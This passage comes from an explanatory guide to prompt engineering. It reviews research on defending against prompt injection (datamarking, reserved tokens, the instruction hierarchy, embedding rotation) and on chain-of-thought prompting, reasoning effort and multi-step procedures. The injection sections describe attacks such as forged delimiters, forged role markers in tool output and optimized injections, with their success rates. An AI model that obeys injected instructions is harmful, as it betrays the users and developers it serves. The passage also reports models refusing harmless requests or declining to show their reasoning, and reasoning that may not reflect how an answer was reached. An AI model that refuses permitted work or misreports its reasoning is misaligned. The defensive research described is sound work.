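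Fine-tuning raised the open models' average separation to about 96%, but their average utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. The models also became worse at carrying out the extra task when it was a real instruction.

### Marking every word

A delimiter marks only the edges of a passage, while the "datamarking" method in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) marks the whole passage. Software replaces every space in the untrusted text with a rare character, so the shop's policy would read "Laptops:^14^days^from^delivery." The system message explains the mark and tells the model to take no instructions from marked text. An attacker can't escape the marking by faking the end of the passage, because the software also marks the text that follows.

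Microsoft researchers tested this on 1,000 documents that each contained an order to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized the documents with no defense, the attack worked about 60% of the time. A warning in the system message hardly helped. Adding delimiters cut the attack's success rate by about half, and datamarking cut it to 3.1%.

Hines and colleagues also tried encoding the text in base64, which turns it into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The attack success rate fell to 0.0% for summaries and 1.8% for questions about a document. GPT-4 could still work well with encoded text, but GPT-3.5 Turbo made many more mistakes. Datamarking didn't reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on four standard language tests. They recommend at least datamarking and advise against relying on delimiters, because an attacker who learns the system prompt can easily copy them.

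All 1,000 attacks were variations on one simple idea, though, and nobody adapted them to the defense. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a similar method from Google, which inserts a special marker into emails every eight characters. The marker helped mainly by breaking up the tokens of the phrases that trigger an attack, and Google expected it to work poorly in some languages. So the method may work more because the model fails to recognize the attack as an instruction than because it recognizes the text as data. Microsoft's version may work partly the same way, because replacing the spaces also changes the tokens.

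### Reserved tokens

Software can stop people from copying a delimiter if the delimiter has its own reserved token that ordinary text can never produce. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, built such a system from Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. The developer supplies the prompt and the data separately. The software deletes any text in the data that would turn into a reserved token, and repeats this until nothing changes, since deleting one string can join the pieces on either side into another. It then puts reserved tokens between the prompt and the data.

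To teach the model what the reserved tokens are for, Chen and colleagues trained it on both ordinary examples and examples with a second instruction hidden in the data, sometimes with imitation delimiters. They trained it to answer the real prompt and ignore any hidden instruction.

They then measured how often different kinds of attack made the models print a certain word:

| Attack | Llama, undefended (%) | Llama, StruQ (%) | Mistral, undefended (%) | Mistral, StruQ (%) |
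|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instruction only | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Fake answer, then new instruction, with made-up delimiters | 29 | 0 | 71 | 0 |
| Fake answer, then new instruction, with the real delimiters | 96 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| Wording refined by another language model | 97 | 9 | 100 | 36 |
| Wording optimized using the model's internal calculations | 97 | 58 | 99 | 56 |

A delimiter can make a model easier to attack. The undefended models had learned in training that a new instruction follows a certain string, and an attacker who used that string succeeded 96% of the time. StruQ stopped this attack completely, with almost no change in the quality of normal answers.

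Retraining the model this way didn't stop attacks that were automatically tailored to each prompt. The strongest of these attacks require access to the model's internals, which most attackers of a commercial product don't have, but attacks refined by another language model don't require that access. Developers who use a model through an API also can't retrain it this way.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

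StruQ separates trusted instructions from untrusted data, but a customer's message to the shop has elements of both. The shop wants the assistant to answer the customer's question but doesn't trust the customer to change its rules. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *The Instruction Hierarchy* by training a model to give system messages the highest priority, followed by user messages, then text from tools such as a web search.

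Researchers at OpenAI made two kinds of training examples for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different priority levels, and trained the model to respond as if the whole request had been in the system message. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-priority instruction, or to refuse if there was no sensible answer. They treated every instruction in a web page as conflicting.

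The trained model's resistance to attempts to extract its system message improved by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) improved by over 30%, although the training contained no examples of them. Simply describing the hierarchy in the system message worked far less well. However, the trained model refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks, and the researchers thought a determined attacker could probably still beat it.

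OpenAI now ranks the system message above the developer's, followed by the user's and then text from tools. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, put the rule in mathematical form. B₀ is the set of all possible responses, and Cᵢ is the set that the i-th role's instructions allow, starting with the highest role. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

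Suppose the shop's developer asks for replies of at most 30 words. If a customer asks for Spanish, the model should satisfy both requests with a short reply in Spanish. If the customer asks for 200 words, the model can't satisfy both, so it should keep to the developer's limit.

Taken literally, the formula discards a customer's entire request for 200 words in Spanish, including the choice of language. It also allows a line in a web page asking the assistant to praise a certain laptop, if that line doesn't contradict anyone's instructions. Wallace and colleagues' stricter treatment of web pages avoids this second problem.

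Models from 2024 often didn't follow the ranking even in simple cases. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models with contradictory rules about format. For example, the system message required at least ten sentences and the user asked for a blog post of fewer than five. Across 1,200 combinations, the share of responses that followed only the system message's rule ranged from 9.6% for Qwen2.5-7B to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share was 29.9%. Without a conflict, the models followed 75% to 91% of the same rules.

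Telling the model to always follow the system message's rule helped some models, and GPT-4o reached 63.8% on the simpler prompts. The models also had biases, such as favoring lowercase over capital letters, that could override the system message's priority. Their responses rarely mentioned the conflict.

Some of the other responses in these results followed neither rule, so they can't all be counted as following the user's. The system message also always came before the user's message, so a model that tended to follow the most recent instruction would appear to disregard the ranking. And a model that follows the user's rule on the number of sentences might still follow a system instruction not to reveal a password.

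Later models do better, at least on OpenAI's own tests. GPT-5-Mini followed the higher-ranking instruction in 84% of conflicts between system and user instructions. Guo and colleagues then trained it on simple tasks that a program can grade, while another model kept generating new attacks, and the figure rose to 95%. The test conflicts came from people trying to break earlier OpenAI models, so these percentages aren't comparable with Geng and colleagues' results.

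The same team paid 127 people to attack the models and offered bounties for success. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of their tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the retrained version, even though they made more attempts against the retrained one. When a second copy of the model checked each response, the success rate fell to 7.1%. But an automated attacker that trained against the retrained model kept getting better. Retraining also made the model slightly worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

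A hierarchy also makes the labels on messages more valuable to attackers. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes attacks that forge the chat template's role markers in a tool's output to make the text appear to come from a more trusted source. A well-trained model then gives the forged text more weight, so the software that assembles the prompt has to label every piece correctly.

### Marking data inside the model

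Willison (2025) quoted a passage suggesting that prompt injection might be unsolvable in today's language models because they have no mechanism for marking which tokens have authority. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) tried to build such a mechanism in *ASIDE*. A model first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Normally a token gets the same numbers whether it comes from the developer or from a stranger's email. ASIDE groups the numbers for each data token into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The software decides which tokens to rotate based on the text's source, so nothing written in an email can undo the rotation.

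The researchers applied ASIDE to six open models and trained them on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. For comparison, they trained the same models with special tokens around the data and a prompt explaining the tokens. The ASIDE models' separation scores were 12.3 to 44.1 points higher. On four tests of indirect injection, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, from 15.3% to 8.8%, from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%.

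The results varied widely between models. On the test where the average fell to 28.1%, the rate for Mistral 7B dropped from 33.4% to 9.6%, while the rate for Llama 2 7B dropped only from 44.3% to 43.7%. Still, the rotation itself seems to matter, because the model followed the injection almost twice as often when the researchers gave the injected words the normal embeddings.

ASIDE requires retraining the model, and it only works if the software knows in advance which text is data. The experiments covered only single exchanges. The attacks came from existing collections, so the results are little evidence of how well ASIDE resists an attacker who tunes the wording against it.

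### Success rates in 2026

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, the generation before GPT-6, show the progress large laboratories have made against prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports figures from an August 2026 update to the system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by a model OpenAI had trained to find weaknesses. Indirect attacks, hidden in material such as emails, web pages and files, succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol. Against the other two versions, Terra and Luna, they succeeded 3.32% and 2.94% of the time.

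These figures are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments and don't measure the chance that a real product gets hacked. If an attacker tried 20 times and each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − 0.0377)²⁰, or about 54%. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attack that fails once may well fail again, but an attacker can also learn from each failure.

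Developers can make attacks harder by keeping their instructions in the system message and sending outside text in a separate message, as Wallace and colleagues advise. Some attacks will still succeed, and the harm they can do depends on what the model is allowed to do. The shop's assistant can only write replies, so a successful injection might produce a silly or misleading answer. If the assistant could also issue refunds, the shop would need a check that doesn't depend on the model, such as an employee's approval.

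## Asking for reasoning before the answer

The numbered steps in the shop's prompt make the model write out its reasoning before it replies to the customer. Researchers call this a chain of thought. In 2022, asking for one could double or triple a model's score on mathematics problems. Most current models reason without being asked, so asking for it now often adds little, and some models may refuse the request.

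### Why the steps can change the answer

A model produces each token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers. If it has to answer immediately, it must do all the work within those layers. Writing intermediate steps first gives it another pass for each token, and later passes can build on the results already written, so the text serves as a kind of working memory.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A model got 27 when it gave only the answer. When it wrote out the steps, it calculated that 3 apples were left, then added 6 to get the correct answer, 9.

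If x is the prompt, z a reasoning text and a the answer, then

p(a | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) × p(a | x, z)

The sum runs over every reasoning text z the model might write. The first factor is the probability of that text, and the second is the probability of the answer given that text. The model writes only one z in each run, so the sum describes the average over many runs.

Asking for reasoning first can raise or lower accuracy, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a model gets a hard question right 40% of the time when it answers directly. When it reasons first, its reasoning is sound in 80% of runs, and 95% of those runs end in the right answer. The reasoning is flawed in the other 20%, and only 10% of those runs end in the right answer. Accuracy rises to 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 78%. Now suppose the model gets an easy question right 98% of the time when it answers directly. Even if its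 reasoning is sound in 95% of runs and those runs always end in the right answer, accuracy falls to 95.5% when flawed runs are still right only 10% of the time.

The order matters too, because reasoning written after the answer can't improve it. If the model writes the answer first, the probability of the answer and reasoning together is p(a | x) × p(z | x, a). Summing over all possible reasoning texts gives p(a | x) again, because the probabilities of those texts add up to 1. The request for an explanation might still shift the answer a little, since it is part of x.

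Wei and colleagues tested this with LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. They used GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, and two artificial tasks. In one, the model had to join the last letters of two names, and in the other it had to work out whether a coin was still heads up after several people had or hadn't flipped it.

| What the model wrote | GSM8K (% correct) | Last letters (% correct) | Coin flips (% correct) |
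|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 5.8 | 49.0 |
| Row of dots, then answer | 6.4 | 7.2 | 50.7 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 0.0 | 50.2 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3 | 77.5 | 99.6 |

Reasoning after the answer was no better than no reasoning. The dots, which gave the model extra tokens without content, didn't help either. The content of the steps clearly mattered, but this doesn't prove that extra computation is useless by itself, because LaMDA had presumably never learned to use dots.

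An early answer can also drag the reasoning along with it. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, show Llama-3.1-8B answering a question about how much water is in a mixture of two drinks. It began with "16 liters", which is wrong, then correctly calculated 15, and then kept going until it had talked itself back to 16. (The researchers picked this problem because it shows the failure well.)

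Asking a model for steps doesn't guarantee that they come before the answer. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) added "Let's think step-by-step" to prompts that asked for a score, and GPT-4 sometimes gave the score before the reasons, or gave no reasons at all. An explicit instruction to give reasons first fixed the order, but the scores still matched people's judgments less well than scores given without any reasoning.

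Developers can make the same mistake in an output format. If the category field comes before the reason field, a model that doesn't reason beforehand will choose the category and then justify it.

### Large gains, mostly in mathematics

Wei and colleagues put eight worked examples with written steps in the prompt, without an explicit instruction to reason, and the model imitated them. This raised the GSM8K score of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, from 17.9% to 56.9%. The 8-billion-parameter version's score fell from 4.9% to 4.1%. Small models wrote fluent steps that made no sense. On problems that needed only one step, the large model scored 94.1% with or without the written steps.

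A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) that the examples weren't necessary. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write its reasoning. Then they sent the question and the reasoning back to the model, followed by "Therefore, the answer is". The two calls correspond to the two factors in the formula, with the first producing z and the second producing the answer given z.

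Asking OpenAI's text-davinci-002 for reasoning before the answer raised its accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

On StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the phrase's apparent gain of 42 points came from the wording of the request for the final answer. Accuracy rose from 12.7% to 54.8% with the phrase, but when the researchers used a plainer request, the model scored 54.3% without the phrase and 52.3% with it. On GSM8K, the phrase still raised accuracy with the plainer request.

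Each run produces only one of many possible reasoning texts, so a developer can also run the prompt many times and take the most common answer. This answer is a rough estimate of the one with the largest sum in the formula. With PaLM, this method raised the GSM8K score for the step-by-step phrase from 43.0% to 70.1%. The cost rises with the number of runs.

By 2024, people were using the technique for almost everything. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers to find where it helped. It raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks together, the average score was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without.

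Sprague and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign. They also separated planning a solution from carrying it out, and found that written steps mainly helped with carrying it out. But results were better when the model only translated the problem into a formal plan and a solver program did the calculation than when the model did both.

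This suggests that any benefit from the shop's prompt comes mostly from comparing prices. If the comparison matters, the developer could have the model name the two products and then subtract the prices in code.

### Models that already reason

The instruction to reason is only useful if the model wouldn't have done it anyway. McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, gave leading models from 2023, 2024 and 2025 up to 300 true-or-false logic puzzles each, with and without an instruction to think step by step. The puzzles used rules that contradict reality and included irrelevant facts. These are some of the results:

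| Model | Correct, no instruction (%) | Correct, step by step (%) | Output tokens, no instruction | Output tokens, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 83.0 | 75.0 | 2 | 123 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 73.3 | 86.3 | 88 | 271 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 93.3 | 93.0 | 300 | 430 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 94.3 | 95.7 | 1,812 | 1,990 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 98.7 | 98.7 | 214 | 700 |
| o3 (2025) | 96.7 | 90.7 | 891 | 1,055 |

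Without the instruction, GPT-4 usually wrote only "True" or "False", while GPT-4o already wrote about 300 tokens. That probably explains why the instruction changed so little for GPT-4o. The instruction more than tripled the length of Gemini 2.5 Pro's output without changing its score.

o3's drop looks too large to be chance, but it may not show that the instruction damaged the reasoning. Some runs failed or hit a token limit, and the scoring counted unclear answers as "False". With one worked example in the prompt, o3 answered every question correctly. GPT-4's result shows that the instruction was not a sure gain even in 2023. GPT-4 also did much better with a worked example, scoring 94%.

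Pushkin and colleagues found that the phrase slightly improved GSM8K scores for two 7-billion-parameter models that already tended to write out their steps. Mathstral, a specialized mathematics model, rose from 83.8% to 86.1%, and Qwen2.5 rose from 88.6% to 90.9%. Llama-3.1-8B, which often started with the answer, rose from 67.3% to 81.4%.

Worked examples written by people, the original way of prompting for reasoning, now made the first two models worse. Mathstral reached at most 74.2% with them. The researchers think the examples distract a model by making it imitate someone else's style and format. Their results support this, since examples that Mathstral wrote itself did much less harm. The human-written examples still helped Llama.

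All three models are small and fairly old. *Omanic* (2026), a benchmark of questions that require four linked steps, shows how differently the same request can affect different models. On the last step, a chain-of-thought prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 49.0% to 75.5% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 75.6% to 56.3%. The accuracy of the Gemini 3 Flash preview hardly changed (79.4% and 80.9%).

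### From a phrase to a setting

Reasoning models learn during training to reason before they answer. According to *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025), Galactica, a science model from 2022, already used a special token around a section for "working memory". In 2024, OpenAI trained o1 to spend more time thinking before it responds, and kept the thinking hidden. DeepSeek-R1, from 2025, was rewarded in training for putting its reasoning between a pair of tags.

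Developers control this reasoning mainly through a setting. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for running language models, OpenAI's levels of reasoning effort run from "none" to "max", and OpenAI bills the reasoning tokens as output. The paper also reports that raising the effort setting from 25 to 100 on one open model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, increased its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many output tokens.

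The gains are less regular outside such benchmarks:

- On commonsense puzzles, extended thinking added 3.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for Claude Opus 4.6 in *BrainBench* (2026), but Claude lost 20 points in one category.
- On simple tasks with letters, such as recognizing palindromes, *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 without thinking and 0.819 with it when the prompt contained one example.
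- On two tests of reasoning about what other people believe, more effort made no significant difference in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026).

Factual questions are a partial exception to the pattern that Sprague and colleagues found. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), turning on thinking improved most models' results on two sets of such questions. GPT-5 gained 50.3% on the harder set, FRAMES. But with minimal thinking it declined to answer 75% of those questions, and much of the gain may come simply from answering more of them.

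Reasoning levels aren't comparable between companies. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) notes that "none" turns reasoning off in OpenAI's interface, while the lowest level in the preview version of Gemini 3 Flash still allowed a little reasoning. A developer who switches models therefore has to test again to choose the level.

Anthropic now treats asking for a chain of thought as a fallback for when thinking is off. It suggests asking the model to think the problem through first, then put the final answer in `<answer>` tags so that software can extract it. Thinking is always on in several of its newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. In Anthropic's tests, an instruction to answer directly didn't stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above, and the company recommends lowering the effort instead.

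Telling a model not to think can also backfire. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, that model sometimes puts stray thinking tags in its visible reply when thinking is disabled, and a system prompt rule against thinking makes this more common. With thinking disabled, it may also write a tool call as ordinary text, so the tool never runs. For most tasks, thinking at low effort works better than no thinking and costs about the same.

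The same guide warns that Opus 5 may decline prompts that ask it to write out its reasoning, verbatim or in a fixed format. The shop's 2023 prompt asks for written reasoning in four of its five steps. A developer moving it to such a model should remove that request and ask only for the reply, perhaps with a short explanation. The line of Python that hides the reasoning from customers would then be unnecessary.

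Anthropic says that asking a model to check its answer reliably catches errors, especially in code and mathematics. But Opus 5 already checks its work, so the request only adds time and tokens.

### Reasoning and the other instructions

A prompt usually contains rules as well as a problem to solve. The shop wants a friendly tone, no products from other shops and perhaps a reply of 30 words, and a model can overlook such rules while it reasons.

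Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, tested 14 models on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with rules that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. They ran each prompt with and without a request to reason step by step, and checked only the final answer. The request lowered the share of rules followed for 13 of the 14 models. Llama-3-8B dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped only from 90.6% to 90.2%.

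In a manual review of the answers, reasoning helped with some rules, such as producing valid JSON or using the letter q six times. But models that reasoned went over word limits more often, and more often added a well-meant explanation or translation that broke a rule. In one type of failure, the model planned the content carefully but missed a simple requirement like writing in lowercase.

The researchers also measured how much attention the model gave to the words of the rules while it wrote the answer. In most cases attention was lower after reasoning, and on average it dropped more where reasoning had led to more broken rules. The detailed comparison they show comes from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, and it doesn't establish that the lower attention caused the failures.

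*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 open models built for reasoning on 420 mathematics problems, from primary school to competition level. Each problem came with one to three rules, such as answering in Chinese or ending with a certain phrase. The best model, Qwen3-14B, followed all the rules in only 50.7% of its answers.

In the three models they examined more closely, adherence fell as the reasoning got longer. This could be because harder problems lead to longer reasoning, so they tested length directly by inserting the word "Wait" whenever a small model was about to end its reasoning. The more often they did this, the fewer rules the model followed. Training the same model with a higher token limit per response also reduced adherence, but it improved mathematics scores. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the model followed all the rules in 19.1%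 of cases and averaged 28.7% on mathematics tests. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the figures were 14.3% and 39.8%.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, found no meaningful link between the length of the reasoning and adherence. Their prompts were mostly short writing tasks, while competition problems can take thousands of tokens of reasoning, so the effect may appear only at greater lengths.

If the problem is the distance between the rule and the answer, repeating the rule after the reasoning should help. When Fu and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-32B, the share of answers that followed all the rules rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but the share of correct solutions fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. With Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, the repetition barely improved adherence, and correct solutions fell from 51.9% to 30.0%.

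Li and colleagues tested four other fixes:

1. Adding worked examples often made things much worse. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 77.3% to 44.5% on IFEval.
2. Having the model review and revise its answer in a second call helped 11 of 14 models on IFEval, but hurt 10 of 14 on a test with more complicated instructions.
3. Letting the model decide whether to reason helped most models moderately. They tended to choose reasoning too often.
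4. Training a separate classifier to decide gave the most consistent improvement. It brought Llama-3-8B back up from 59.0% to 69.7%.

The researchers measured these improvements against the prompts that asked for reasoning. Even with the classifier, most models did slightly worse on IFEval than with the original prompts, so the easiest fix for simple writing tasks with strict rules was apparently not to ask for reasoning.

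These findings may matter less for stronger models. When Li and colleagues turned on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's built-in thinking, its score fell by 0.4 points on IFEval and 0.8 on the harder test. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compared five Qwen3 models with and without thinking and also concluded that the effect depends on the rule. Neither Fu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested a model as capable as today's leading ones. Still, a developer who raises the effort to get better answers should check that the replies obey the other rules.

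### The steps as an explanation

The reasoning a model writes may not explain its answer. In the formula, the second factor is p(a | x, z), so the answer can depend directly on the prompt x as well as on the reasoning z. For example, when a customer asks the shop's assistant for a laptop recommendation, the model might write that it chose one for its battery life when it actually picked that laptop because it comes first in the product list. In the extreme case, p(a | x, z) is the same for every z, and the reasoning has no influence on the answer.

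*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested how much the answers of 16 models depend on their reasoning steps. The researchers removed one sentence of the reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed. They also gave the model each sentence alone, and shuffled the order. For most of the general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary, meaning that removing them changed the answer. In one example, GPT-5.4 wrote five steps to judge whether a film review was positive. It gave the same answer when any one step was removed, and when it was given any one step alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, depended on its steps much more, with 54% of them necessary on GSM8K.

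The paper calls the unnecessary steps "decorative", which is perhaps too harsh. If five sentences all say a review is negative, removing one leaves four, so the test can't show whether the model needed at least one of the five. A capable model can also recalculate a missing step from the question. A low score therefore means a developer can't assume the answer came from the steps, but it doesn't mean the steps were false.

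A model's answer doesn't always show how sound its steps were. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's chains of thought that ended in a correct answer and found that two had reached it by coincidence. Of 50 that ended in a wrong answer, 46% were almost right, with a minor error such as a miscalculation or a missing step.

With reasoning models, the developer often doesn't see the reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor deployed models, notes that OpenAI's interface returns only summaries. Anthropic's can return summaries too, and for some models it omits the reasoning by default. A summary is one step further than the reasoning itself from whatever produced the answer.

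Written steps are still useful for finding mistakes. If the model writes that the Chromebook costs more than the desktop, a developer can check this against the price list and see what went wrong. Changing the suspected cause and running the prompt again is a more reliable way to find out why the model recommended a certain laptop. If reordering the product list changes the recommendation, the battery life wasn't the whole reason.

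## Numbered procedures and chains of prompts

The numbered steps in the shop's prompt get the model to reason before it replies, and they also fix what it has to consider and in what order. "Let's think step by step" would prompt reasoning too, but it leaves those choices to the model. A developer might specify the steps because they tend to produce better answers or because they matter in themselves. For example, if a bank's assistant has to confirm a caller's identity before discussing an account, skipping the check is a failure even when the caller is the account holder.

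### Steps as a small program

Written as code, the shop's five steps would look roughly like this:

```
1. specific = does the message ask about a specific product?
2. if specific: listed = which of those products are on the list?
3. if listed: assumptions = what does the customer assume about them?
4. if assumptions: check each one against the product information
5. correct any false assumptions and reply
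```

A real program stores these results in variables and evaluates every condition exactly, whereas the model records them only in the text it has written and evaluates each condition by predicting more text. If it writes in step 3 that the customer assumes nothing, step 4 has no assumption to check, and the reply may repeat the customer's mistake without any error message appearing.

The second question in the course's demonstration was "do you sell TVs?" A product category doesn't count as a specific product, so the conditions in steps 2 to 4 weren't met. The model wrote in step 1 that TVs weren't on the list, then went straight to the reply, where it wrote that the shop doesn't sell them and listed what it does sell. Skipping those steps was a sensible reading of the conditions, but the prompt also required a line of reasoning for each of the first four steps and had no instruction for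 steps that don't apply.

The answer still reached the customer because the code keeps the last piece of the output, however many pieces there are. A complete output splits into six pieces, but the one about TVs split into only three. If the code had selected the sixth piece, Python would have raised an error and the customer would have received the fallback apology, even though the model had written a good answer. A simple fix is to have the model write "none" for any step that doesn't apply, and to have the code count the pieces before using them.

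A procedure also has to contain everything needed to carry it out, and procedures written for people often don't. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (2026) gives the example of a rule that expenses above $250 need a manager's approval. The rule leaves out where a model can find the manager's ID and which software it should use for the request. In *SOP-Bench*, Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025) quote a clinic's registration procedure that has staff verify a patient's insurance at two steps, without explaining how to do it or why it is done twice.

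Filling such gaps can help a lot. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) rewrote the business procedures in SOP-Bench so that each step named the exact tool and its inputs, gave decision thresholds and covered unusual cases. They also marked requirements with words like MUST and SHOULD. The success rate of DeepSeek V3.2, a large open model, rose from 61% to 83%. In early experiments, adding only the capitalized words made almost no difference.

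### How errors add up

If N steps each succeed independently with probability p, they all succeed with probability pᴺ. At 98% per step, five steps all succeed about 90% of the time (0.98⁵) and twenty steps about 67% (0.98²⁰).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to get the number of steps H at which the success rate has fallen to s:

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

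If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, its success rate for the whole procedure falls to one half after about 34 steps. At 99%, this takes about 69 steps. Halving the error rate per step therefore roughly doubles the length of the procedure a model can complete half the time, but it raises the success rate of a five-step procedure only from 90% to 95%.

The formula underestimates reliability if the same messages cause failures at every step. Suppose 2% of customers write something unintelligible, and the model fails every step for them and no step for anyone else. Then each step is 98% reliable, and the whole procedure is also 98% reliable, however many steps it has.

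It is also too pessimistic if the model can repair its mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,403 errors by agents (models that act through software) and found that the agents recovered from 725 of them without help. The recovery rate was 55% on computer tasks with screenshots but only 33% on a set of web tasks, where the lack of screenshots in the records may have made some recoveries harder to confirm.

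The formula is too optimistic if one error makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this by having models keep a running total, looking up a number in a list and adding it each turn. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes they put in, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and even very large models were affected. But Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did just as well even when all the earlier answers were wrong.

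*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model, with illustrative rather than measured numbers, to show how much recovery from errors matters in a multi-step run. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if errors are never repaired, compared with about 60% if each step has a 25% chance of repairing an existing error.

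Wang and colleagues also had Claude analyze 95 real runs that had failed. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. Because the sample included only failed runs, these figures don't measure how often agents recover in general, but they do suggest that a procedure should include a step where the model, or preferably code, checks the results so far against the facts.

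In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026), Panda, Kadasi and colleagues gave 15 open models arithmetic procedures in which each step combined two earlier results. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. Models often stopped before the last step or gave no readable answer. Some of the difficulty came from the arithmetic, since repeated multiplication produced enormous numbers, and accuracy was much higher on procedures that used only addition or subtraction.

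The simple formula can also mislead when applied to these averages. If 63% of runs succeed at 5 steps and errors are independent, practically none should succeed at 95. But the average combines strong and weak models, and a strong model can still succeed on long procedures where a weak one nearly always fails. A developer therefore needs to measure the error rate of the specific model on the actual procedure.

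### Splitting the work into several calls

A developer can also chain prompts, giving each step or group of steps its own call to the model and using code to pass the results along. The shop already does this in a small way, with one call to classify the message and another to answer it.

The answering call could be split further. One call would return the products the customer mentions and any assumptions about them. Code would then look up the prices and compare them, and another call would write the reply. This has several advantages:

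- Code can inspect each result before anything depends on it, for instance by checking that every product name is on the shop's list.
- Code can repeat a single failed step. If it catches every failure and the second attempt is again 98% reliable, the step's reliability rises to 1 − 0.02², or 99.96%, and twenty such steps all succeed about 99% of the time. In practice some errors look like correct results, and a model that misreads a message once may well misread it again.
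- Code can decide which step comes next. If the list of products is empty, as with the question about TVs, the program can go directly to a prompt for general questions.
- Each call can start without the mistakes of earlier ones. When Sinha and colleagues removed the earlier turns from the history of models that weren't thinking, past errors did less damage.

The disadvantages are time and lost context. If each call takes two seconds and needs the result of the one before, a chain of five takes ten seconds. Every call also needs its own instructions, and often a copy of the same product list. The call that writes the reply has only the information the code passes to it. If the customer mentioned that the laptop is for a child starting school, but the earlier call returned only product names and prices, the reply can't take that into account.

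Anthropic says its recent models handle most multistep reasoning internally. It still recommends separate calls when developers need to inspect intermediate results or enforce a particular order. It says the most common chain has the model write a draft, review it against criteria and then revise it.

### Tests with business procedures

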